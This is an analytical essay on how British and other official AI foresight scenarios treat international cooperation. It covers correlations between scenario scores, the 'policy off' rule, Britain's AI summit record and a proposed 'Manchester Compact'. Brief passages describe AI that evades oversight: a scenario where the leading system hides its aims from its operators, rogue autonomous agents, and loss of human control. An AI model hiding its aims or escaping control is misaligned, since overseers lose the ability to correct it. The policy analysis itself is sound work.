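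The scores can also show which features tend to appear together. The usual measure is a correlation, which runs from −1 (one score falls steadily as the other rises) to +1 (they rise together). A value near 0 means little or no straight-line relationship. In 2023, the average capability score is 3.6 and the average cooperation score is 1.8, so the first step in calculating their correlation is to subtract those averages from each world's scores and multiply the two differences.

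| World (2023) | Capability minus 3.6 | Cooperation minus 1.8 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1.4 | −0.8 | −1.12 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.32 |
| AI "Wild West" | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.12 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| AI Disappoints | −2.6 | 1.2 | −3.12 |

The products add up to −4.4. The squared differences add up to 11.2 for capability and 2.8 for cooperation. The square root of 11.2 × 2.8 is 5.6, and dividing −4.4 by 5.6 gives a correlation of −0.79.

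The same calculation for the other axes gives these results.

| Correlation of cooperation with | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| Openness | −0.33 | +0.34 |
| Safety | +0.22 | +0.69 |
| Use | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| Job losses | – | −0.76 |

Officials chose these five points when they wrote the scenarios in 2023, so the correlations reflect their assumptions and are not evidence about the world. The correlation of −0.79 means that they mostly put capable AI in the less cooperative scenarios, not that capable AI makes states cooperate less. The five scenarios are not a sample of possible futures, so testing the correlations for statistical significance would make no sense.

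The experts in the 2023 workshops judged that low cooperation fitted with high capability, because a race between states might connect the two. They also judged that high cooperation fitted with safer systems, tighter control over access and wider use of AI. The scores match the first judgement closely and the others weakly or not at all. Cooperation has no correlation with use in 2023, and in 2026 the correlation has the opposite sign to the one GO-Science still expected.

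The correlation between AI capability and cooperation is −0.79 in the earlier set and −0.29 in the 2026 set. Augmented Growth also accounts for this difference, because it combines fairly capable AI with a 5 for cooperation. Among the other four 2026 worlds, the correlation is −0.82. The 2026 set therefore keeps the old assumption that more capable AI goes with less cooperation in its reworked worlds, and adds one world that does not follow it.

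Single worlds have this much influence throughout. AI Disappoints contributes −3.12 of the −4.4 in the worked example, and the correlation among the other four worlds is only −0.30. For cooperation and safety in 2023, the outlier is AI Disrupts the Workforce, which scores 5 for safety and 1 for cooperation. Leaving it out raises the correlation from +0.22 to +0.82, so the other 2023 worlds fit the experts' view that safety and cooperation go together.

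Debatable scores matter just as much. If Open Frontier and Transformation Economy exchanged their cooperation scores, as the wording of the axis suggests they should, the 2026 correlation with capability would shrink from −0.29 to −0.11 and the correlation with safety would grow from +0.69 to +0.87, without any change to the ten stories.

The correlation between job losses and cooperation is a good reason not to read too much into any of these numbers. At −0.76 it is the strongest in the 2026 set, yet GO-Science lists no direct connection between the two. The two worlds with the lowest cooperation scores have the most capable or most widely used AI, and they also have the highest job losses.

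Departments that use only some of the worlds get a different mix of assumptions about cooperation. The Department of Health and Social Care picked Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which score 5, 1 and 1. Its planners therefore have no world from the middle of the scale, such as Slow Burn, where rival states compete with little agreement but no crisis.

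## How other official foresight exercises treat cooperation

GO-Science made cooperation one of the axes along which its AI futures differ. Some scenario sets from other governments and intergovernmental bodies do the same. In others, cooperation is the theme of one world, or it results from something else, such as a famine or a revival of trade. Some writers keep it the same in every world or don't describe it at all. These roles can overlap, because a world built around cooperation still needs an account of how states came to cooperate.

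Five official exercises cover all of these roles. Two are general and treat AI as one technology among many. The National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the American intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) looks ahead to 2055.

The other three are about AI. Two come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies. The first (OECD, 2024) concerns how the world governs AI. The second, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), describes how far the technology might advance. *Foresight on AI* (2026), by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, is about everyday life with AI.

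| Exercise | Worlds | Method | Role of cooperation | Most cooperative world, and what produces cooperation there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, March 2021, to 2040 | 5 | Long-term trends, then three questions about what could change | Theme of one world, a result in others | Tragedy and Mobilization: a global famine and the mass movement that follows it |
| UK Ministry of Defence, September 2024, to 2055 | 4 model worlds and 5 pathways | Two-by-two grid, then pathways shaped by shocks | An axis in the grid, a result in the pathways | Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation: dangers that all states share |
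| OECD, October 2024 | 4 | Two-by-two grid | Close to an axis, but the grid measures what global governance achieves | The ideal case: a global system that gives weight to both safety and access |
| Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026, to 2030 | 4, each with 2 variants | Published research, expert interviews, extrapolated trends | Background | None, since the worlds differ only in the pace of AI progress |
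| Policy Horizons Canada, February 2026, with stories set in 2035 | 4 | Published research and conversations with officials and experts | Background, not described | None |

### Cooperation as an axis

The UK Ministry of Defence comes closest to GO-Science's approach. Its futures team builds a grid of four scenarios from two variables. The first is who holds power, ranging from strong states to a wide spread of companies, cities and other groups, and the second ranges from cooperation to intense competition. Strong states that cooperate produce Multilateralism, in which almost all of them settle disputes through shared institutions. Strong states that compete produce Multipolarity, a world of rival blocs. If power is spread out, cooperation produces a Network of Actors, where companies and the leaders of very large cities help to govern, and competition produces Fragmentation, where cooperation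 is rare.

The UK Ministry of Defence is clearer than GO-Science about cooperation between allies. In its Multipolarity scenario, the members of each bloc cooperate under a leading power, but the scenario is still on the competitive side of the grid because the blocs compete with each other. The imagined world in which only allies agree on AI standards would therefore count as competitive on the ministry's grid, though it is near the top of GO-Science's 2026 scale. This could confuse officials, because GO-Science wants its AI scenarios to be a shared baseline across government, and the ministry also wrote its scenarios partly for officials outside defence.

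The grid also includes agreements between companies, which GO-Science's axis leaves out. In one of the ministry's pathways, a sign to watch for is a network of commercial actors taking the lead on technology regulation while governments lose control.

The ministry doesn't expect any of the four worlds to appear in pure form. It lists cooperation and confrontation as one of five pairs of opposing trends that are happening at the same time. Its examples of cooperation are the enlargement of NATO and a United Nations initiative to protect the high seas. Both went ahead while new conflicts broke out, so a single position on a scale from confrontation to cooperation can't represent the two trends. The ministry also wrote five pathways to show how shocks might move the world between the four types. Each pathway leads from the present to a different mixture of them.

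The OECD also used a two-by-two grid in 2024, with safety and responsibility on one axis, inclusion and access on the other, and no axis for cooperation. The four worlds differ in how much priority the global AI governance system gives to each aim. In the ideal world, the system secures trustworthy AI that benefits everyone. In two middling worlds, it pursues one aim at the expense of the other, and in the worst world it achieves neither.

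This makes it hard to tell what role cooperation plays. The grid assumes some kind of global system, so it has no obvious place for a world in which states never build one, except perhaps the worst case. A good result also doesn't strictly require states to cooperate. One dominant country could supply safe AI cheaply to everyone else, and that world would do well on both axes, at least until the country changed its terms. The OECD made shifting power relations a discussion topic for every world, so they don't distinguish one world from another.

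The purpose of the scenarios helps to explain this design. According to the OECD (2025), they were a main input to informal talks at its Global Strategy Group, and came from an expert group that had spent its first year sorting through more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy needs. Canada and Greece chaired the talks, which lasted a day and a half on 15 and 16 October 2024, under a rule that let participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Countries from outside the organisation, business groups and trade unions joined the opening part, and members then met alone to discuss the consequences for the OECD.

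Many of the OECD's participants, unlike GO-Science's readers, represented governments that would themselves do the cooperating, so it was reasonable to present good governance as a matter of priorities. However, the grid contains no causes, so a planner can learn from it what a well-governed world would achieve but not what would make rival states agree to build one.

### A famine that brings states together

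The most cooperative scenario in any of these sets is probably Tragedy and Mobilization, which begins with a famine. It comes from *Global Trends 2040*, a general foresight exercise rather than one about AI. The National Intelligence Council published the report in March 2021, more than two years before the first AI safety summit. The council stressed that the report gave its own view, not the coordinated position of the intelligence agencies or American policy.

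The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* starts from trends in population, environment, economics and technology, then considers how societies and states might respond. It uses three questions to turn the remaining uncertainty into five worlds: how severe global problems become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. Severity is the main difference between the worlds. In three of them, problems worsen gradually and the rivalry between the United States and China shapes most of what happens. In the other two, including Tragedy and Mobilization, the shocks are so severe that the rivalry matters less.

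In the National Intelligence Council's scenario Tragedy and Mobilization, warmer and more acidic oceans ruin major fisheries in the early 2030s while changes in rainfall cut grain harvests. Food prices rise, hoarding spreads and famine follows. Protesters bring down governments, and thousands die in three days of violence in Philadelphia after rumours of a bread shortage. Young people in many countries join a movement for drastic environmental change and support the organisations doing relief work.

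Between 2034 and 2036, Green parties win elections in several European countries, and the EU then launches a campaign at the United Nations for much more international aid. China joins because the famine has hurt it badly and its leaders want to calm unrest in the big cities. Australia, Canada and the United States follow slowly, as environmental parties gain strength there too.

This coalition creates the Human Security Council, an organisation open to states and other groups. Members commit to verifiable action on food, health and the environment, even when it is painful for richer members. Those that don't comply risk expulsion and public boycotts. On paper, this arrangement is much stronger than the hard-to-check agreements in Augmented Growth, GO-Science's most cooperative world.

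Cooperation in the scenario depends on the famine, a movement that crosses borders, election victories in the right places and a major authoritarian power with its own reasons to join. If the Green parties had lost, or if China had put down its unrest by force, the same famine could have had a different outcome. Russia and several oil exporters resist throughout, and the Council observes that countries tied to the fossil fuel industry are the slowest to change. If the pattern held for AI, the countries that earn the most from it would be the slowest to accept limits, and they include the two whose agreement matters most.

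The sequence in the American scenario is also slow. The famine strikes in the early 2030s, but the EU does not begin its campaign until the middle of the decade. GO-Science's scenarios end in 2030, which leaves hardly any time for such a sequence. In Augmented Growth, governments reach their agreements within about four years, which is fast by comparison.

Separate Silos, the National Intelligence Council's other scenario of severe shocks, ends in the opposite way. In it, decades of job losses in some countries, trade disputes, and cross-border health and terrorist threats lead states to put up barriers. By 2040 separate economic and security blocs have formed around the United States, China, the EU, Russia and a few regional powers. Nuclear weapons spread, joint work on climate and health falters, and most of the world's internet is behind national firewalls. New Security Beat, a blog on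 environment and security, notes that the scenario resembles the OECD's Multitrack World, in which clusters of states with separate digital systems distrust each other and lose interest in cooperating.

Comparing the Council's two stories suggests why severe shocks might unite states in one case and divide them in the other. The threats in Separate Silos seem to come from other countries, so closing the border looks like protection. In the other story, closing a border does little about failing oceans, and the famine reaches China and the richer Western countries as well as the poor ones. AI could present both kinds of danger. A government can try to keep a rival's spyware out of its networks, but it has far less hope of keeping out a system that spreads by itself through computers everywhere.

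The Council gives some reason to doubt the hopeful version. It cites COVID-19, the largest shared shock of recent decades, as a stark example of how weak international cooperation on health crises had been.

The UK Ministry of Defence bases its most cooperative pathway on the same idea and labels it as an assumption. In that pathway, disruption from climate change leads a new wave of activists to put pressure on governments. Growing organised crime, a new lethal pandemic, the spread of highly destructive weapons and severe failures in space systems are further reasons to cooperate. AI is not one of these threats and is relevant only to the list of signs that the pathway may be under way, which includes a global agreement on technology regulation and knowledge-sharing, new arms control talks among major powers and a reformed United Nations Security Council.

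Crises instead reduce cooperation in two of the ministry's pathways. In one, a devastating regional war leaves states unable to agree on a common approach, and the world deglobalises. In the other, a run of smaller crises keeps governments so occupied with short-term problems that they stop cooperating, and some eventually fail. Across the two general sets, severe shocks or mounting crises drive five worlds, and states end up cooperating more in only two of them. Because the worlds were chosen to contrast, this count doesn't show how likely each outcome is, but it does suggest that neither body regards disaster alone as enough to increase cooperation. The ministry includes the question of what could lead to greater cooperation between states among the big uncertainties it leaves open.

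The American scenarios are unlikely to get a direct successor. In August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) announced that it was abolishing the Strategic Futures Group, the team that wrote *Global Trends*. In its *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation, ODNI accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and said that officials had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and judged that it broke professional standards and ran counter to the president's national security priorities. The 2021 scenarios are therefore the team's last, and they predate almost all of the diplomacy on AI.

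### Cooperation through trade or leadership

Some of the scenarios reach a degree of cooperation without a disaster. In the National Intelligence Council's Competitive Coexistence, the United States and China prioritize economic growth and rebuild their trade. They still compete over political influence, technology and strategic advantage, but the risk of a major war is low. International cooperation and new technology keep global problems manageable. This scenario is fairly close to the high end of GO-Science's 2026 axis.

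Trade helps restrain rivalry because each side would lose something by breaking off relations. The Council was evidently unsure how far planners could rely on this. In Separate Silos, governments split up supply chains, economies and technology that many economists had believed were too entangled to separate. They do so at enormous cost, because of security fears and disputes over governance. Anyone who hopes the chip trade will restrain rivalry over AI can therefore find one scenario in the set where trade restrains rivalry and another where it doesn't.

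In the ministry's pathway The Current System Endures in a Multipolar World, cooperation depends instead on one country taking the lead. A resurgent United States puts diplomatic, economic and military effort into preserving the existing order. Other states follow partly because open and democratic societies attract them, and partly because they want access to markets and a share of new technology. The pathway begins with Ukraine surviving as a free state, backed by a united West. An American-led coalition then takes the initiative on common problems and works with opponents where that seems useful. Competition remains, and the ministry still counts military strength among the deterrents to a major war.

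China takes the lead in the Changing Spheres of Influence pathway. It sets technology standards, manages shared spaces such as the oceans and outer space, and draws other states into its bloc through economic coercion and dependence. The ministry describes a world of separate spheres in which states deal with each other for gain. Many countries in this world might use the same AI standards, but some would do so out of dependence rather than cooperation.

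The leadership pathways share a weakness as guides to AI. In each, the explanation is mostly a large event unrelated to the technology, such as the outcome of the war in Ukraine or the recovery of the Chinese economy. That may well be realistic, but it leaves an official responsible for AI policy with little to act on, apart from maintaining good relations with whichever power ends up ahead.

### Cooperation in the background

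Hobbs and colleagues varied only the pace of AI progress across their four worlds, where it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They left relations between states out of the design. They used information up to October 2025 and gave no probabilities. Each world has two variants with a different mix of abilities. In one variant of the world where progress slows, for example, simple robots improve more than in the main story.

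The scenarios can be precise because they concentrate on one variable. In the scenario where progress slows, AI systems in mid-2030 succeed more than half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about two days. Where progress stalls, the figure is four hours. The four-hour estimate is already too low, since by late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

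This exercise includes relations between states as one of several outside influences on AI progress. Geopolitical fragmentation could slow AI by limiting access to computing power, data and skilled people, or it could prompt governments to invest heavily at home. Hobbs and colleagues treat both the direction and the size of the effect as uncertain.

The scenarios leave out politics, so a stall in progress counts as the same scenario whether current methods hit a technical limit, investment collapses or policy deliberately stops development. They therefore don't distinguish a world in which governments have jointly agreed to halt AI from one in which the technology has simply stopped improving. AI systems would be alike in both worlds, but only the joint halt would need inspectors, and it could end suddenly if a single country broke the agreement.

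Hobbs and colleagues treat cooperation and capability separately, whereas GO-Science links low cooperation with high capability. This is useful for studying cooperation, because a planner can consider rapid progress alongside either close cooperation or an arms race without assuming that one pairing is more natural.

Hobbs and colleagues refer readers to the OECD's 2024 scenarios for a fuller treatment of social, economic and institutional influences. The OECD thus has one set of scenarios that varies governance and another that varies capability, and planners have to combine the two themselves. The OECD may also have avoided scenarios about rivalry for diplomatic reasons. Delegations from Brazil, Greece, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Slovenia, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom contributed to the 2026 paper, and it is hard for a group like that to approve a future in which particular countries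 fall out. This is a guess, but it would also fit the OECD's choice to make power relations a discussion topic in 2024.

Policy Horizons Canada went further and described no relations between states. Its four worlds show AI in every public place, AI as a companion, AI that institutions use carelessly, and AI that transforms work. The office drew on 20 insights from an earlier report and illustrated them with invented objects from the 2030s, including a school dashboard that tracks a child's fidgeting and a park sign telling hikers not to trust AI advice about bears. The material is vivid and would help a department responsible for privacy or employment far more than a scenario about treaties would.

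Even so, some of the stories depend on international conditions that the office does not discuss. In one, a faulty update from a single company shuts down more than a million robots around the world, and economists expect it to cost hundreds of billions. The story is mostly about workers struggling to keep services running. Those workers would get help much faster if governments shared information about the fault than if they suspected each other of sabotage.

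In another of the worlds, Canada also attracts a wave of investment in data centres because of its cool climate and clean energy. This presumably requires advanced chips, and probably some foreign capital, to keep crossing the border. In a world like Separate Silos, the same advantages might be worth much less, or only Canada's own bloc might be able to invest. A planner using the Canadian set would have to notice this dependence unprompted, because none of the four worlds includes a trade dispute that would reveal it.

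### Two think-tank sets for contrast

Researchers outside government have also written AI scenarios. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present five for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Like GO-Science, they used expert consultation and morphological analysis. The Centre's *The future of AI* describes possibilities ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, similar to the range Hobbs and colleagues consider. But the Centre made geopolitics one of the themes for readers to follow through the scenarios, along with economic growth, security, the social contract and human agency.

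The Centre for Future Generations seems to have drawn on earlier projects to connect AI with politics. From the American research organisation RAND, it took the practice of tying groups of new capabilities to specific military and geopolitical events. It also looked to the oil company Shell's energy scenarios, where geopolitics and supply shortages can speed up or stifle the adoption of a technology. AI and relations between states therefore influence each other. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge only the effect of relations between states on AI, and keep it outside their scenarios.

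The other set comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, but officials had a substantial part in it. *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day exercise in spring 2025, which CIGI hosted jointly with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. People from government, academia and business took part, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada ran two of the breakout groups. CIGI researchers wrote the report and called the findings preliminary.

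The scenarios are therefore a think tank's work with official help, and it would be wrong to cite them as the Canadian government's view of AI and security. The government office whose own 2026 scenarios leave out relations between states had helped to run a discussion of AI and national security less than a year earlier. This omission probably reflects the office's intended readers, and is weak evidence that Canadian officials think cooperation unimportant.

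## Cooperation as a cause, a result and a government's choice

People who call international cooperation a "driver" of AI futures can mean that it is a cause, a result or a government's choice. Its breakdown can change how AI develops, as when a war cuts off chip supplies, or can result from a sudden leap in AI that starts an arms race. Ministers also choose whether to sign agreements. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) puts all three on one axis. British officials need to distinguish them because they can prepare for such a war and watch for an arms race, but they have to decide for themselves whether to sign an agreement.

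### Chip shortages as a cause

Unpredictable Advanced AI, from the 2023 set, has the most detailed chain of causes. In 2025 a conflict disrupts supplies from a major chip manufacturer, and only the big laboratories can afford the few chips that remain. Open-source developers turn to systems that need less computing power. Several well-known researchers leave the big laboratories to join them because they worry about how much power a few companies hold. Late in the decade this community links several capable but narrow systems into autonomous agents. The big laboratories had not fully expected the design and take some weeks to catch up, and by then hostile groups are already using it.

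The agents then help set blocs of states against each other. Low cooperation is a cause at the start of this scenario and a result at the end, and the single score of 1 covers both.

In Open Frontier, from the 2026 set, a similar event has the opposite effect on capability. Conflict disrupts supply chains, computing power runs short, and AI progress slows after 2028. Businesses again move to models that need less computing power. Both scenarios score 5 for openness, but Unpredictable Advanced AI scores 5 for capability and Open Frontier scores 1. Capability depends on whether somebody finds a way to build better AI with fewer chips, which diplomats can't control. In both scenarios a chip shortage favours open models, but together they give a planner no reason to expect faster or slower progress.

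### Which way the links run

The workshop experts gave a short reason for each pair of outcomes they thought fitted together. Most of these reasons imply that one outcome influences the other, although GO-Science used them only to judge whether the two could coexist.

| Link | Reason in 2023 | Reason in 2026 | Direction implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capability, lower cooperation | Highly capable systems could start an arms race | Rising capability increasingly drives arms races, as it does already | Capability affects cooperation |
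| More open access, lower cooperation | States find it hard to cooperate if nobody controls access | Open developers can compete nearer the frontier if AI needs less computing power and data | Access affects cooperation |
| Safer systems, higher cooperation | Safety is easier to assure if states agree on the process | No country can guarantee security alone | Cooperation affects safety |
| Wider use, higher cooperation | Cooperation helps to prevent large-scale misuse and builds public trust | The same | Cooperation affects use |

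On these reasons, cooperation depends on capability and access, while safety and use depend on cooperation.

If the experts were right, more capable AI makes the world less safe partly by setting states against each other. Diplomacy that kept states cooperating while AI improved would remove some of the danger. But this works only if governments can still choose to cooperate as AI becomes more capable, and GO-Science evidently thinks they can. It gives Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy equally capable AI but cooperation scores of 5 and 1.

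The 2026 set also gives firmer reasons than the 2023 set. In 2023, capable systems "could" start an arms race, and global agreement made safety more likely. In 2026, capable systems were already starting one, and safety required global agreement. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the Transformation Economy scenario, in which AI is fairly secure although states barely cooperate.

### Policy in a set written without policy

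GO-Science wrote both sets "policy off", meaning that it left out new action by the UK government so that officials could test their own proposals against each world. This is sensible for a tax or a regulation. It causes a difficulty for cooperation, which the following argument sets out:

1. The scenarios contain no new UK government policy.
2. When a government joins an international agreement on AI, joining is one of its policies.
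3. Britain is one of the governments that make these agreements.
4. A world's cooperation score rises when governments make them.

GO-Science must therefore either leave Britain out when it describes how far states cooperate, or include British policy in scenarios that are supposed to exclude it.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has stated the rule in the opening premise in several ways. In its 2023 report, it said in one place that it had avoided imagining any new regulations, in another that it had excluded any new British "policy or approach", and in a third that it had excluded new government interventions, without specifying whose. The 2026 rule excludes any policy intervention by the UK government. Only the wording about regulations avoids the difficulty, because it would still allow diplomacy.

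The premise that joining an agreement is a policy is the hardest to deny, because ministers must decide to sign even a declaration with no legal force. Agreements are less closely linked to scores on the 2023 axis, which also covers wars and supply chains, but the high end of the 2026 axis requires nations to agree on standards.

In Augmented Growth, the allies that share safety standards include the Five Eyes countries, one of which is Britain. Britain has therefore adopted a substantial new AI policy by 2030, although the scenario is meant to contain no such policies.

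Suppose officials want to test a proposal that Britain should lead talks on shared safety standards. The proposal looks like a success, or perhaps unnecessary, in Augmented Growth, where the standards already exist, and like a failure in Take-Off, where the arms race has already happened. Both results follow from the cooperation score that the scenario writers chose, so the officials learn little about whether British leadership would have changed anything.

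British policy affects other axes too. For example, the government can speed up the use of AI in hospitals, which would raise the score for use. But people and firms would go on using AI without new policy, so a policy-off world is easy to imagine for that axis. Agreements between states, by contrast, consist of government decisions, and doing nothing is also a decision because other governments notice who stays away.

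### Britain's record as a test of the reply

One objection is that Britain is only one country, so the cooperation axis mostly reflects what other states do, and leaving Britain out would hardly change a score. In 2023 the Government Office for Science warned against overstating any single government's influence, but added that it would be just as inaccurate to assume that nothing a government does makes a difference.

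Britain's behaviour since 2023 offers a way to check this. The four AI summits held between 2023 and early 2026 produced five international texts, none of which is legally binding.

| Text | What signatories agreed | Who signed | Britain's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | To identify shared risks from the most capable AI, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop safety policies at home, cooperating where appropriate | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Hosted and signed |
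| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | To help their different rules for AI work together and to support cooperation between public AI safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU | Co-hosted with South Korea and signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | To work towards shared thresholds at which AI risks become severe | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Co-hosted and signed |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | To widen access to AI and keep it open, ethical, safe and sustainable | About 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, without the United States | Declined to sign |
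| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | To cooperate voluntarily on spreading the benefits of AI, training people and making systems trustworthy | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the United States and China | Signed |

The Paris summit supports the reply. Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, saying it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. About 60 others signed. The United States also refused, which mattered far more, but the statement would have changed little even if both countries had signed, because it set no tests, limits or deadlines.

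The Bletchley summit is evidence against it. Britain proposed the summit, chose its subject and invited China, and the declaration might not have existed otherwise. All 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had already adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the G7 had its own process, but neither focused on severe risks from the most capable systems the way Bletchley did.

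According to the House of Lords Library, the 30 countries that attended the summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. (GO-Science counts 28 participating countries, and the difference may come from how they were counted.) The report's 2025 edition describes how people might lose control of AI. In a "passive" loss of control, for instance, people stop overseeing AI systems properly. The report gives governments that disagree about policy a common account of the evidence, which is a modest but useful kind of cooperation.

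Britain has also had more influence than its size would suggest over the network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The British institute was one of the earliest. The Seoul signatories supported links between such institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members, which do not include China, compare testing methods and run joint tests. In late 2025 the network took a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation, and Britain became its coordinator.

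All this would probably move a score on the 1-to-5 scale by less than a point. The testing network shares methods without binding anyone, and even Bletchley did not stop competition between the leading powers. The reply therefore holds for the scores, which depend mostly on larger countries. It does not hold for the stress test, because a diplomat deciding whether to fund the network or host another summit is asking about the part of cooperation that Britain can affect.

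The record is also evidence that cooperation isn't only a result of AI progress. AI systems improved throughout these years, yet Britain signed in 2023 and 2024, refused in 2025 and signed again in 2026. Two political explanations are that the texts differed and that Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024.

A simple fix would be to define the axis as cooperation among *other* states. Officials could then work through each scenario twice, once with Britain in any agreements and once with Britain outside them, and compare the results. Augmented Growth would need only a small edit, because the EU and the other four members of the Five Eyes could plausibly set standards without Britain.

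### The Manchester Compact

Britain's latest and most ambitious choice is to seek a global AI agreement. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities with growing geopolitical tensions. By September he was offering Britain as an "honest broker" for the agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham also argued that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI, according to Koopman (2026) in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*.

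On 30 November he named the agreement he wanted. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), describes a "Manchester Compact" built on the principle that people must always keep control of AI systems. It has four guardrails:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
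- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of malicious users.

The Compact has no signatories yet, and Burnham has not published a treaty text. The guardrails are aims that do not specify who the independent experts would be, which systems they would check or what would happen to a country that refused. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked AI companies to work with it.

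The Compact goes further than the summit texts. The Bletchley signatories agreed to study risks together, while the Compact's guardrail on independent checks would let outsiders examine what developers do. This is closer to what states have achieved in the Augmented Growth scenario, although even there nobody can reliably confirm that countries comply.

Burnham's reason for acting now was AI progress. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". GO-Science's experts expected rising capability to push states apart, whereas Burnham is using it to argue for bringing them together. AI progress could therefore help or hinder cooperation, depending partly on how governments respond.

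### Favourable futures and the low-regret claim

The 2023 report has no scenario in which something like the Compact succeeds. Most of the experts the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) consulted thought a good future for AI would need national and international government intervention. GO-Science excluded intervention from the scenarios, so it left out favourable futures as well.

GO-Science's rule, as it usually stated it, excluded only British intervention. If the United States, China and the EU agreed strong standards while Britain did nothing new, the scenario would fit the rule and could be fairly favourable. Leaving it out makes sense only if GO-Science meant to exclude new policy by every government, or thought British policy was indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Britain has limited influence. However, GO-Science also had a separate reason to choose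 difficult scenarios, because it wanted to make policymakers uncomfortable.

GO-Science described a positive future outside the five scenarios. The description covers the economy, public services, science and society, with examples such as personalised teaching and faster drug design, but not how states would work together.

Even so, the 2023 report recommends cooperation in every world. GO-Science repeats the same two sentences in the policy notes for all five: more global cooperation would help to prevent or reduce bad outcomes, and fostering it is therefore a key "low regret" action. Each world then adds its own complication:

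- In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source systems cross borders freely, so managing the harm needs a global solution.
- In AI Disrupts the Workforce, economic competition gets in the way, so governments should make arrangements before the large economic effects arrive.
- In the AI "Wild West", regulators face a varied global market in which countries govern AI differently.
- In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the market power of big companies could make global governance even harder.
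- In AI Disappoints, slower progress could make agreement easier, but policymakers might also stop treating it as a priority.

Even if cooperation would help, government efforts to foster it may fail. In the scenario Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, governments spend most of the 2020s fostering cooperation and still can't agree on what to do about the new system. Fostering cooperation is low-regret only if little is lost when it fails, and GO-Science doesn't estimate how much would be lost.

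Some forms of cooperation easily meet that standard. Sharing test methods with other institutes takes few resources, and Britain benefits from better tests even without a formal agreement. An agreement to warn other governments about dangerous incidents is similar.

Burnham's wider strategy has a bigger downside. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. If the G20 talks fail, Britain will have spent a year or more with neither an agreement nor a law. In a scenario like Take-Off, where AI passes human experts in 2029, that delay could matter a lot.

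The government is going ahead with some measures. It plans to pass a cyber security bill that would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, and its latest Budget put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. These measures would help Britain with or without a Compact, so they are better examples of low-regret action than postponing the AI law.

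GO-Science did not repeat the recommendation among its key findings in 2026. Instead, it said that countries outside the frontier would depend on access to technology, partnerships and their ability to operate in a fragmented system. It described those findings as aids to interpretation rather than policy advice, so it may have left out the recommendation for that reason and not because it had lost confidence in cooperation.

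### The Compact in the five worlds of 2026

The following rough stress test of the Compact uses GO-Science's questions about what would make a policy easier or harder. The judgements are illustrative, and GO-Science has not published its own test.

| World | What would help the Compact | What would get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Negotiators have more time between advances | Good defences prevent serious escalation, so governments may see little urgency |
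| Open Frontier | Rogue systems and frequent attacks give every government a reason to act | Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and Western rules have little effect on Chinese systems |
| Augmented Growth | Allies already share standards, and states have agreed some military limits | States cannot reliably check compliance, and the Compact may repeat what exists |
| Transformation Economy | Inspectors could concentrate on two companies | Both companies are American, and Britain has little to bargain with |
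| Take-Off | The danger is greatest here | The leading system hides its aims from its operators, so checks could miss the fault, and governments fear falling behind |

Independent checks face problems in all of these worlds except perhaps Slow Burn, and the reasons differ from world to world. Officials drafting the Compact could use this finding now, for example by deciding how the Compact would treat people who modify open models. For Augmented Growth, the result depends on whether the existing standards count as the Compact, and the policy-off rule gives officials no way to decide that.

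Backcasting suits the Compact better because it starts from a future the government wants and works back to the steps needed to reach it. In 2023 GO-Science offered two versions. Officials could write a new preferred scenario, which suits a strategy meant to shape most of the future, or keep the five worlds and change only the parts the UK can influence. Under the newer guidance, they should also separate the steps the UK controls from those it can only influence.

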